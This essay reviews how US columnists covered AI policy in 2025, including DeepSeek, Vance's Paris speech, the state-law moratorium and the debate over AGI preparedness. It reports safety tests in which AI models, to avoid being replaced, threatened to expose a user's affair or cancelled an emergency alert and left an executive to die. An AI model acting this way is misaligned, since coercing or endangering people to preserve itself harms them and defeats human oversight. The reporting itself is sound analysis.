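She also challenged concerns about AI safety more directly than any other columnist. She wanted Americans to stop "fantasizing about how some future rogue A.I. could attack us" and to prepare for what companies and governments could do with existing systems. Her proposals included protecting computer networks and rebuilding institutions. This was good advice, but her premise that nobody can contain AI doesn't justify dismissing the risk of rogue systems. If she is right, a dangerous model will spread as easily as a useful one, which gives readers who fear rogue systems more reason to worry.

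Bengio warned that week that a closer race usually meant less attention to safety. Researchers at Cisco had put 50 harmful requests to R1 and reported that it refused none of them.

### Friedman's silence, and the minds that didn't change

Friedman, who had called GPT-4 a Promethean moment within a week of its release, did not mention DeepSeek in his February 4 column, *How Donald Trump is making America China's chump*. The column was about a visit to Ford. He reported that China's battery makers were ten years ahead and that Ford had to license their technology, while Trump was threatening the subsidies for Ford's new factories. He named AI among the industries of the future.

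In *How Musk and Swift can resolve US-China relations*, reprinted in the Oman Observer in December, Friedman had already called for a scientific and industrial push like the one that followed Sputnik, mainly with manufacturing in mind. His position on AI did not change. In *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, he imagined a critic calling him crazy for wanting cooperation on AI when America had to beat China to superintelligence, and he defended the idea anyway. Chinese success could have helped his case by making an agreement between equals more plausible, but he did not make that argument.

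Most of the others saw DeepSeek as support for what they had already believed in December. Cowen had told readers in 2023 that China would keep developing AI whatever Americans did. The Wall Street Journal's editorial page distrusted government planning, and its *The DeepSeek AI Freakout* (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek was a private start-up and warned Washington against copying Chinese industrial policy. Tom Wheeler (2025), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, predicted that people would use DeepSeek as an excuse to get rid of oversight. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *How to Respond to the Chinese AI Challenge* (2025) reported that Lina Khan, who had spent four years suing large technology companies for the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that the government should back them now.

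Roose came closest to changing his mind, revising his estimates of costs and of America's lead. He still believed that very powerful AI was near, and R1 probably made him surer of it. Fareed Zakaria thought DeepSeek "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik", according to CNN's *DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is More Than a Sputnik Moment* (2025).

The order of events is also evidence against calling R1 a turning point. Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner had all argued for a race before DeepSeek was known outside the industry, and Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day R1 came out. After R1, writers who framed AI as a race could point to a specific date and to a rival chatbot that readers could download to their phones. But R1 also made the original argument for the race harder to defend. Its advocates had said that a long American lead would leave time for safety, and the lead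 now looked like a few months.

Sputnik led to more money for American science and education, but the panic over DeepSeek did not. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* contrasted the response to Sputnik with Trump's proposals to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, and called the response to DeepSeek one of "anxiety and retreat".

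## 2025: columnists on Washington's turn from AI safety to AI dominance

In November 2023 Ezra Klein thought President Biden's executive order on AI might matter more than the fight at OpenAI. The order had been in force for less than fifteen months when Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The revocation also ended a program for testing the most powerful models. On January 23 Trump signed a replacement, which the Federal Register (2025) published as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

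Trump made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan and ordered agencies to suspend or rescind any actions taken under Biden's AI order that hindered this policy. Trump's order uses the word "safe" only once, when it cites the title of Biden's order.

People who had disliked Biden's order were pleased. The free-market R Street Institute called Biden's whole approach to AI "fundamentally fear-based" in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*. That description leaves out the parts of the order meant to attract foreign researchers and give universities more computing power. On the left, the AI Now Institute saw less of a break, arguing that the government had acted under both presidents as "chief enabler" of the American companies racing toward AGI. Biden's chip controls fit that description better than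 his testing program does.

### Vance in Paris

Within days, columnists were writing mostly about DeepSeek. They first wrote widely about the new policy in February, after Vice President JD Vance explained it at a summit in Paris. The British government had started the series in 2023 as the "AI Safety Summit", and the French hosts renamed theirs the "AI Action Summit".

Vance said on February 11 that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off and would protect the dominant companies. According to the extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he also promised that AI would "never replace human beings" and thought too many of the industry's leaders missed this point. About 60 countries signed the closing statement. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD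 Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'* that China signed it and the United States did not.

The Paris summit had mostly turned away from AI risk before Vance spoke. Kevin Roose wrote that "the doomers have been sidelined" in *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit* (2025), a column he filed before the speech. He gave two reasons. Emmanuel Macron's government wanted a cheerful summit, and its envoy, Anne Bouverot, had complained in her opening remarks of "exaggerated fears". The industry had also noticed that politicians were easier to excite about AI if they weren't worried that it would kill them. *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (Axios, 2025) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had told delegates the day before the speech that the biggest risk might be missing out.

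Roose's own complaint was that the officials he met were discussing how to govern systems that were already several years old. Demis Hassabis had said in Paris that AGI could arrive within five years, and other executives expected it sooner. Roose compared the officials to people on horseback trying to fit seatbelts to a passing Lamborghini. He acknowledged that the executives' timelines might be badly wrong.

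Parmy Olson attacked the speech in a Bloomberg column that the Taipei Times (2025) reprinted. She wrote that the American industry was hardly "just taking off" when Nvidia had an effective monopoly on AI chips and American companies controlled much of the cloud. She wanted the voluntary promises companies had made at earlier summits to become legal requirements to test new systems and publish the results. She also argued that nobody would put growth ahead of safety in aviation or healthcare.

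Olson's facts about the industry are a good answer to Vance, because a dominant industry can afford to run tests. Her example of the danger is much weaker, because a refund would fix the harm. A Washington Post writer had asked a ChatGPT agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for $31, including fees and a tip. Olson also thought that the Paris statement did almost nothing for safety, which makes America's refusal to sign it a small loss.

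Newsletter writers who followed AI safety closely blamed the French at least as much as Vance. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that the summit was supposed to build on promises companies had made in Seoul about dangerous capabilities, but ignored them. Zvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* collected reactions from researchers, one of whom asked readers to imagine a climate summit renamed the "Energy Action Summit" and full of fossil fuel companies.

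Conservative writers praised Vance's speech. Díaz, in *JD Vance*, a column for The American Spectator, found only its flattery of France excessive. Hodges (2025), in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, welcomed the attack on European caution but also quoted a line that critics tended to skip, in which Vance said he didn't mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window". The computer scientist Andrew Ng went further than Vance in *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, a letter in his newsletter. He wanted people to replace the phrase "AI safety" with "responsible AI" because, he argued, language shapes thought.

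### What Vance told Douthat

Ross Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome in May, mostly about religion, immigration and trade. Near the end of the interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025), he asked whether AI was likely to drive an economic revolution during the administration's term, and what worried Vance about AI short of the apocalypse.

Vance was relaxed about jobs. He said people in the 1970s had predicted that cash machines would put bank tellers out of work, but there were now more tellers than before, doing better work. He thought truck drivers might get more sleep and spend their time on local deliveries. Douthat pointed out that this assumed a fairly slow pace of change, and Vance agreed.

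Matthew Yglesias disputed Vance's bank teller example in Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*. He noted that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He also argued that truckers can't count on moving to local deliveries, because driverless taxis already handle city streets. He thought Vance was talking like an investor concerned only with higher productivity, when a politician also has to deal with the consequences, such as how to pay for Social Security out of payroll taxes if payrolls shrink.

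Yglesias also accused Vance of not engaging with the downsides. That is right about work but unfair about the rest of the interview, where Vance described many of them. He feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots designed to hook them to other people, who have needs of their own. He thought that "we could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity". He had read the forecast of catastrophe by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and Douthat's previous guest. But he proposed no policy on any of this. He was still worried about chatbots in September 2026, when he told a Christian podcaster that there was "weird spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

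Douthat ended his questions on AI by asking Vance whether the American government could pause if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. "I don't know," Vance said. He feared that if America paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI.

This was more candid than anything in the Paris speech, but the reasoning is flawed. Douthat had asked about systems that people were losing control of, and a system its owners can't control is not much use as a weapon against China. Vance answered as if a pause could only mean giving up an advantage. Three months after urging Europe to follow America's lead, he also said that the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" through the changes AI would bring, and that he hoped the Catholic Church would provide it.

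### The ten-year moratorium

On May 22, the day after the interview came out, the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill. One clause would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems ...".

Supporters of the moratorium worried about the number of state AI bills. AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) counted more than 1,000 that year and argued that legislators were rushing to make up for their slowness on social media. A count of proposed bills is a better measure of legislators' interest than of the burden on companies, since most bills die. Estimates of how many existing laws the moratorium would have suspended also varied. O'Donoghue's *A Patchwork of State AI Regulation Is Bad. A Moratorium Is Worse* (2025) referred to thousands of state and local rules, while Reason's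 *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws at nearly 100. The clause's phrase "automated decision systems" is loose enough to explain much of the gap.

Some opponents accepted that the patchwork was a real problem, as O'Donoghue did in her title. In *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*, Lichfield told supporters who called the ten years a "learning period" that it was hard to think of a better way to learn than 50 experiments at once. *A Dangerous Plan to Win the AI Race Is Circulating*, a Washington Post guest essay by New York University researchers, objected that Congress would be cancelling the states' protections without having passed any of its own.

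Dario Amodei's guest essay in The New York Times on June 5 got the most attention, because he ran one of the companies that the moratorium would have freed from state laws. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quoted it at length. Amodei understood the worry that a patchwork of state laws could slow the country down against China, but he called a ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument". He believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and "in 10 years, all bets are off". He argued that the moratorium would leave states unable to act, with no national policy to fall back on.

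Amodei proposed a federal transparency standard instead. Developers of powerful models would have to adopt and publish a policy for testing them, and disclose what they did about the risks they found. States could pass similar narrow laws until the federal standard replaced them. To show why this was urgent, he described a test in which a model learned that its user planned to replace it and threatened to reveal the user's affair unless he changed his mind. "This scenario isn't fiction," Amodei wrote. The model's behavior was real, but Anthropic's testers had made up the user and the affair.

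Critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argued that his essay looked like a reasonable middle ground only because the rest of the industry had moved so far, and that weak regulation would be as bad as none. Anthropic already published much of what he wanted to make compulsory, so the standard would have been a bigger burden for its rivals. He also did not object in principle to overriding the states, as long as Congress passed a federal rule first. Still, his demands were modest enough for a governor to sign, and California passed roughly this law in September as SB 53.

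The Senate rewrote the moratorium as a condition on $500 million of new broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was worried about state laws protecting children online, and she agreed with the sponsor, Ted Cruz, to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed, and early on July 1 senators voted 99 to 1 to strike the clause. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted to strike the clause once it was clear the measure would fail.

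The vote was still a defeat for Microsoft, Meta and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, who had all pushed for the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Catastrophic risk had little to do with the vote. Maria Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with Blackburn, talked about robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

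### Friedman and Mundie's referee

On July 23, Trump published the AI Action Plan he had ordered in January and signed three executive orders that sped up permits for data centers, promoted exports of American AI and barred the government from buying what he called "woke AI". Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) later called the policy an "utterly reckless pursuit of unfettered AI development", which is an overstatement because the plan also included research on how models work and tests of the strongest ones for threats to national security. But in his speech that day, Trump described AI as a race that America had started and was going to win.

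Thomas Friedman quoted that speech in his September column and called such talk "jingoistic chest thumping". He had worked out his reply with Craig Mundie, the former Microsoft executive who had shown him GPT-4 in 2023. Friedman argued that AI would force the United States and China to cooperate even as they competed, because it was going into everything from toasters to pacemakers. Products with AI collect data and can change their behavior after they are sold, so he expected each one to raise the suspicions Washington already had about TikTok. He asked readers whether they would let a surgeon give them the world's best artificial hip if it ran on Chinese AI. He feared that without shared rules, the two countries would end up trading soybeans for soy sauce.

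Mundie proposed a "trust adjudicator", a referee built into every AI system that America, China and their partners made. It would check each action before the system took it. It would apply the written law first, since both countries forbid murder, theft and fraud. Where no law applied, it would use widely shared beliefs, such as honesty and respect for life, which Mundie called *doxa*, a Greek word. He and some colleagues had trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it rudimentary moral reasoning. He said the experiment showed promise, but the column includes no results.

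Three working groups, modeled on the nuclear talks between America and the Soviet Union, would handle the technology, the law and the diplomacy. Countries that refused to join could not sell AI products to the members or connect to their systems.

Friedman admitted that all this might be impossible, because machines might already be clever enough to evade ethical controls. There is also a more basic problem. Mundie's starting principle was that only AI can regulate AI, so the referee would itself be an AI system, and someone would have to make sure it judged as its makers intended. Anyone who could build a referee that reliably recognized threats to human well-being would already have solved much of the alignment problem. In the same column, Friedman described tests in which more than half of the leading models cancelled an emergency alert and left an executive to die so that they would not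 be replaced. A referee might be easier to check than the system it watches if its job were narrow, such as identifying theft, but judging what serves "human flourishing" is much broader.

The difference between American and Chinese law is another difficulty. Friedman wanted every AI product to obey the laws of its host country, so neither side would have to adopt the other's values. But Chinese law also punishes political speech, so an American company selling in Shanghai would have to build in a censor that checked every action in advance.

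Friedman's plan is better suited to regulating trade than to stopping terrorists and scammers, which he also wanted it to do. Threatening to shut a maker of artificial hips out of a market could well work, but it wouldn't deter someone who downloads an open model and removes the referee. Friedman also borrowed his procedure from nuclear talks, although he knew that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is controlled by private companies.

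Friedman also assumed that Xi Jinping felt the same way about winning as Trump did. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution disputed this in *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, an episode of Douthat's podcast. He said it was hard to call the contest a race because the two countries wanted such different things from AI. If Chan is right, an agreement about ordinary products may be easier to reach than Friedman thought, but it may be harder to interest Beijing in one about superintelligence. Friedman wrote about the subject again in 2026.

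### The December order

Republicans kept trying to override state AI laws. In November a House leader suggested putting a moratorium in the annual defense bill, and someone leaked a draft executive order meant to do the same without Congress. Protests, some from Republican state officials, delayed the order for a few weeks, and Trump signed it on December 11. He could not repeal state laws himself, so he set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose laws his administration judged too burdensome.

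Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025), written days before the signing, gave the motives as "conservative ideology, cash, and China" and pointed out that the order would threaten laws in Utah and Texas as well as in California and New York. Supporters of a moratorium had a better argument than the one they had used in the summer. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* defended a ban on state laws governing model design and performance. A company can't easily train a different model for each state, so there is a good case for one national rule on that point. That case doesn't extend to state laws on how landlords or hospitals use AI, which the House clause would also have frozen, and it supports a national rule more than having none.

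### Who moved first

Hardly any columnist took up AI dominance because the government did. Ben Shapiro and Tyler Cowen were writing about the race with China before Vance spoke in Paris. Writers at Reason and the American Enterprise Institute had opposed the pause letter and SB 1047 before they defended the moratorium. These writers saw Washington as having come around to their view. Altman and Amodei had also written about abundance and the contest with China before the election.

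Columnists at the big papers mostly resisted the turn from AI safety to AI dominance. Olson, Roose and Friedman all thought in 2025, as they had before Trump took office, that the government was taking AI too lightly.

But their side did change how it argued. Amodei presented transparency as a way to "beat China and build A.I. that is safe and trustworthy", and Friedman presented a safety mechanism as a way to save trade. Two years earlier, Peggy Noonan had called the proposed six-month pause too short. Now Douthat raised a pause only as a hypothetical question, and the vice president replied that he didn't know whether the country could manage one.

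## March 2025: the argument that government must prepare for AGI

Three weeks after Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, Ezra Klein released his interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the previous White House on AI. Kevin Roose followed on March 14 with "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." Joshua Rothman's New Yorker essay "Are We Taking A.I. Seriously Enough?" came out in early April. All three thought that very capable AI might be close and that American institutions had done almost nothing about it. They agreed less about who should act, and none had a full program.

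### Klein and Buchanan

Klein said that people in the AI laboratories had long thought AGI was five to 15 years away. Now they and people in government were telling him it was two or three years away, and he thought they were right.

He also drew on his own experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports. He had asked it about the tension between James Madison's Constitution and today's polarized national parties. Within minutes it produced a report he thought at least as good as the median of what teams he had worked with could write in days.

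Both kinds of evidence have problems. Insiders see new systems before the public does, but they also need investors, and Read pointed out in his newsletter that they had been whispering about imminent breakthroughs for years. Klein was a good judge of the report because he had written a book on polarization. But Read quoted the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought the report format was making people trust the tool too much, as fluent conversation had done with the first chatbots. He added that people underestimated how hard it is to check ten pages of facts. And one good report on a subject scholars have covered thoroughly is weak evidence that machines will soon do most work at a computer.

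Buchanan treated AI mainly as a question of national security. The Defense Department had paid for early work on the internet, microchips and GPS, he said, but private companies had built the new AI systems, so officials had no early say in their development. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)*, a recap for people in marketing, went further, describing the systems as the product of "zero government involvement". That overlooks decades of federal grants for neural network research.

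Buchanan expected the country with the best AI to have an advantage in breaking into computer networks and in searching intercepted data that no team of analysts could read, and he wanted America to get there before China. He worried about how loosely people in the industry talked about their work at San Francisco house parties. He also thought safety rules could help an industry grow, as he believed they had helped the early railroads.

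Klein pressed Buchanan hardest on jobs. He said that if AI was half as big as Buchanan seemed to think, it would disrupt labor markets more than anything before it, and that labor economists had no idea what to do. Surely, he said, someone in the White House had thought about this, but Buchanan had few concrete answers.

Klein then described a wider frustration with people in AI policy, who would tell him that the most transformative technology in history might be two or three years away, but when he asked what to do, things got "a little hazy". The Biden administration had kept almost everything voluntary and asked companies only to share safety data, yet the investor Marc Andreessen and others who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible had fiercely attacked the administration. Klein wondered whether the two sides were fighting about any actual policy, and asked Buchanan to reconcile the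 calm tone of their conversation with its starting point.

Buchanan replied that it was consistent to expect the technology soon "without having the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He said an official should understand a measure before taking it. He thought limits on chip sales to China were worth having early because they gained time, and that the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested models, had given the next administration something to build on.

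This is a reasonable defense of an administration that had little warning, but a poor reason for the next one to wait. Governments regularly plan for wars and epidemics whose details they can't predict, even though most of those plans are never needed.

### Roose's forecast

Roose expected that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027. He thought people would then argue about whether it counted, and that the argument would hardly matter. He also wrote as though he expected AGI itself in about 2026, and AGIRecord's *Kevin Roose*, a page on an anonymous website that tracks forecasts, gives that year as his prediction. The two predictions differ because a company can time its announcement to suit its marketing.

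Roose's first kind of evidence was the same as Klein's. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis all expected AGI within a few years. Because Roose knew they profited from saying this, he also cited Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Buchanan, who had no AI products to sell.

Roose relied more than Klein did on what the models could already do. Early chatbots had stumbled over simple arithmetic, but the best models now earned medal-level scores on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and researchers had to write harder tests. A partner at the start-up investor Y Combinator had said that AI wrote nearly all the code at a quarter of the companies in its latest group. Roose used the tools constantly and found it hard to believe that any serious user thought progress had stopped.

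The test scores were the strongest part of this argument because people outside the companies could check them, but they measured a narrow skill. The AI Now Institute objected that such tests mostly ask clear questions with definite answers, so they are poor evidence that AI will produce the cures and inventions that companies promise.

Roose concluded that hardened skeptics were giving people "a false sense of security". He feared a repeat of what happened with social media, when people noticed the risks of Facebook and Twitter only after the companies had become too entrenched to change.

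### Rothman's two futures

In WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, Rothman discussed his essay with David Remnick, The New Yorker's editor. Rothman gave no date but described two possible futures. In one, AI learns to improve itself, perhaps within a year or two, and people have little chance to intervene. Hinton, whom Rothman had profiled for the magazine, feared this, and Rothman considered it a real possibility. Rothman said that a functional government would step in, but "we don't have one really." In the other future, the technology takes longer and the public can set limits.

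Smartphones were his main evidence that people should not wait. In 2025 school districts like his were still debating whether to ban them, years after phones had changed children's lives. With AI he wanted the discussion to start earlier, and to include people like himself, "a humanist who works in media". He suggested a law against computers that pretend to be adults and prey on children. He had also heard people who work in AI say schools might go away, and he thought parents and teachers needed to say they didn't want that.

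Rothman's case is the easiest of the three to defend, because it requires only that AI will eventually matter a great deal. But nearly all his proposals depend on AI developing more slowly, and for faster development he wanted a government that he didn't think America had.

### What they asked for

Together, the three writers and Buchanan made requests in most of the areas that a government preparing for AGI would have to cover.

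- On cybersecurity, Roose called for stronger defenses. Buchanan was concerned about foreign spies stealing models from American laboratories.
- On export controls, Buchanan defended the limits on selling advanced chips to China.
- On government hiring and adoption, Klein wanted managers to be able to hire, fire and reorganize more easily. He also told Buchanan that it was slightly damning that the White House had not used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write memos, which Marcus thought would have been a security risk.
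- On jobs, Klein asked for a plan. Roose suggested that schools teach children to use AI and put social and emotional skills ahead of technical ones that might soon be obsolete.
- On testing, Buchanan pointed to the AI Safety Institute, and Roose wanted rules against the most serious harms.
- On international talks, none of the three writers made a major demand, and Buchanan's priority was staying ahead of China.

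Roose also suggested, in one line each, modernizing the electricity grid and speeding up approval of drugs that AI had helped to design. Klein developed the drug idea further in Conversations with Tyler's *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda (Ep. 236)* (2025), when Tyler Cowen asked him how the federal government should prepare for AGI.

Klein expected that within five to ten years, AI tools, including narrow ones such as AlphaFold, would design molecules much more likely to succeed in trials. Researchers, who already struggled to find enough rats, monkeys and human volunteers, would then have far more candidates to test. He thought AI would generally produce much more of something first, which would overwhelm whichever office had to deal with it. The government would need more people in some places and fewer in others. If AI found better ways to generate energy, for example, the offices that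 issue permits would matter more.

This was a better answer to "what should we do?" than anything Buchanan had given him. It specifies which agency would come under strain and why. It also doesn't depend on AGI, since much of it would follow from better versions of 2025's tools.

### Cutting the government to make room for AI

Cowen instead suggested that layoffs should come early in any preparation for AGI. He cited Midjourney, an image-generation company that had eight employees at its most inventive, and asked why a few people directing AI systems couldn't run parts of the government. He imagined a foreign aid agency with 350 employees plus AGI, giving away more money than before.

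By then, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was firing federal workers in large numbers, and some people defended the cuts as a way to prepare for AI. Klein agreed that the civil service rules were archaic and thought liberals should feel some shame for having left reform to Musk. But he wanted to see the AI working before anyone lost a job to it. He said that people would still be needed to give vaccines, and that DOGE had fired nuclear safety staff without realizing it and then tried to get them back.

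In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell described telling someone close to DOGE that destroying the government's ability to make decisions would hurt America. The person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026." Farrell argued that cuts like DOGE's follow naturally from the belief that AGI is near, because nobody needs an expensive agency to fund scientists if a data center is about to hold a country of geniuses. He returned to the subject in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, where he objected that such accounts treat bureaucracy as a problem of central coordination.

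One conversation can't show how much AGI mattered to DOGE. Cowen, who was more sympathetic to DOGE, guessed that perhaps a fifth of the people involved saw the project as preparation for AGI. Even so, the belief Roose and Klein wanted officials to adopt could lead them to do something Klein considered reckless.

### Does preparing pay if AGI is late?

Roose wrote that people should start preparing for AGI at once, even if his forecast was wrong and it arrived in 2036 instead of 2026.

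Someone who thinks AGI by 2028 is very unlikely can still support a good deal of preparation. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $50 billion of harm if AGI came by 2028, but would otherwise be useless. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of AGI by 2028 is above 2 percent. If it also brings $500 million in benefits whether or not AGI comes, the chance need only be above 1 percent. Marcus, who put the chance at almost zero, could reasonably reject measures that were useful only if AGI came by then.

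The claim about 2036 is harder to assess. Even if everyone knew that AGI would come that year, the question would be whether to prepare in 2025 or later, when people would know more. Starting early makes sense for preparations that take years to complete or remain useful for years. A long power line can take a decade to plan and build, and an agency needs years to develop expert staff. By contrast, teaching a ten-year-old to use the chatbots of 2025 would do little for them at 21, in 2036.

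A measure must also do little damage if the date turns out to be wrong. Cowen's layoffs fail this test, because an agency that cut its staff in expectation of AGI couldn't do its work if AGI didn't arrive. Export controls are a mixed case. They help America most when AGI is near, because China has no time to replace the missing chips. Over eleven years, Chinese companies might have time to build their own, and the controls might give them a motive to do so.

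Government preparation also depends on which technology leads to AGI, and Marcus argued that it probably wouldn't be language models. If he was right, tests designed for chatbots might be of little use on later systems, and much of the money for data centers would have gone into the wrong technology. He thought the obvious precaution was to fund a wider range of research, and was dismayed that Klein and Buchanan hardly mentioned research at a time when Trump was cutting it.

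Most of what Roose asked for, such as a better grid and stronger cyber defenses, passes these tests because it was sensible with or without AGI. That makes his argument safe but limited. If he was right that AGI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, these measures would not be nearly enough. The measures that might be enough, such as forcing companies to stop, would do a lot of harm if he was wrong.

He did consider the danger of overreacting. Some technology leaders worried that fear of AGI would lead to heavy regulation. He answered that the Trump administration wanted to speed AI up and that the companies were spending too much to slow down by themselves. This was true in March 2025, but it concerns the politics of that year and is no reason to think any particular rule would be wise.

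### Marcus on what Klein left out

Marcus accused Klein of neglecting the case against his predicted date for AGI. Klein had not discussed reports that OpenAI's Orion project, meant to become GPT-5, had disappointed the company, which released it as GPT-4.5. He had not mentioned that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that AI had so far done little for economic growth, or that xAI's Grok 3, which Marcus described as 15 times the size of its predecessor, had also disappointed people.

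Marcus also listed things that an AGI should do reliably but that current models did not. It should apply an abstract idea to cases unlike its training examples, reason with abstractions, keep track of individuals and facts about them without making things up, and understand complicated sentences. He had published the same list in a book in 2001, and he argued that problems unsolved for a quarter of a century were unlikely to all be solved in two or three years. His favorite example was arithmetic, where OpenAI's o1-mini often failed to multiply two numbers of about 20 digits each, which a good scientific calculator can do every time.

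Marcus was right that Klein had heard only one side, since Buchanan broadly shared Klein's expectations. His argument from history is weaker, because most of the computing power and money that companies have used on these problems came in the last few of those 25 years. GPT-4.5 was mainly a test of making models bigger, and it lacked the step-by-step reasoning training behind much of the progress that impressed Roose. Multiplication is a fair test of whether a model has learned a general rule, as Marcus intended, but it matters less for jobs because a model can use a calculator, as accountants do. By 2026, capable coding agents had made Klein's timeline look more plausible than it did in March 2025, and the three years he allowed end in early 2028.

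Marcus praised Buchanan for gently urging humility about the timetable. Klein wrote to Marcus to suggest that Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to do, and Marcus added a note conceding that Klein might well be right. Klein's reading fits the conversation better, because Buchanan had just said that it was consistent to expect the technology "pretty soon".

### Whom the story served

The AI Now Institute cited both Klein's episode and Roose's column in its account of how AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had argued that people would never organize themselves to solve climate change and that AGI had the best chance of solving it. On that reasoning, the pollution from data centers is part of the solution to climate change. The institute added that the promise of AGI keeps money flowing to the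 few companies that already control the computing power.

It also discussed the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, in which the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on ambitious AI research, partly from fear of Japan. The program didn't produce what its backers had promised. This is a useful warning about crash programs, but one failure is weak evidence about systems that hundreds of millions of people were already using by 2025.

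In its most direct reply to Klein and Roose, the institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of those surveyed, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Klein's listeners should have heard this. But the question was only about scaling, and the companies were also adding new methods, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI soon.

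A claim deserves closer scrutiny when someone stands to gain from it, and Buchanan's preferred policies do favor American laboratories, since chip controls slow their Chinese rivals. But self-interest doesn't explain everyone's views. Hinton had left a highly paid job to warn people, and some readiness measures, such as rules on testing, would cost the companies money.

Read's objections were about journalism. He told CJR that he would like a believer in AI's promise to explain why cryptocurrency had not worked out as its promoters promised, and why readers should trust the new promise. He also thought that how many jobs AI replaced would depend on decisions by a few bosses and politicians, over whom journalists still had some influence. In his newsletter he compared waiting for AGI to waiting for a messiah, after whose arrival people would no longer be in control.

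This last criticism is the strongest, because the word "prepare" does make AI sound like a storm. Klein did better when he questioned Buchanan about jobs, and Rothman's whole essay urged people to decide what they wanted. Read also noticed that in Klein's Deep Research example, AI replaced people who worked for Klein, not Klein himself.

### Too vague or too mild

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who had once worked for Klein, responded in Understanding AI with *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*. Lee wrote that lots of people wanted policymakers to take AGI seriously, and he asked what that would mean. Klein had put nearly the same question to Buchanan, and he did not fully answer it in his own columns either, though in 2023 he had argued for specific rules on audits, liability and interpretability.

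Some people who already feared superintelligence thought the conversation was absurdly calm. They argued that officials who believed a few companies were two or three years from building machines this powerful should want to nationalize the companies or ban the work. Even a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence by 2028 would justify that, they said. A commenter on Read's newsletter thought Buchanan and his colleagues lacked plans because they had never really believed a world-changing AI was coming.

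That may be unfair to Buchanan, because governments often fail to act on dangers their officials sincerely believe in. For example, many public health officials expected a pandemic before 2020. But a plan would have been better evidence of belief than a forecast.

One speaker, Mark Beall, who had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, did propose drastic action. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he warned that no army could defeat a superintelligence that had escaped human control and no treaty could bind it. He called for "complete mobilization" to protect the country, promote its technology and prepare for what was coming. His premise leads more naturally to stopping development than to mobilizing, because an American superintelligence that escaped control would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one.

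### What governments did

The Trump administration took up some of these requests. The cybersecurity proposals in its July 2025 AI Action Plan included secure data centers for the military and intelligence agencies and a center where companies could share warnings about AI-related threats. That year, CISA, the agency that defends civilian networks, lost about a third of its staff.

The government went back and forth on export controls. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and by August it had allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200. Buchanan had wanted the controls to gain time, and the announcement gave up some of it.

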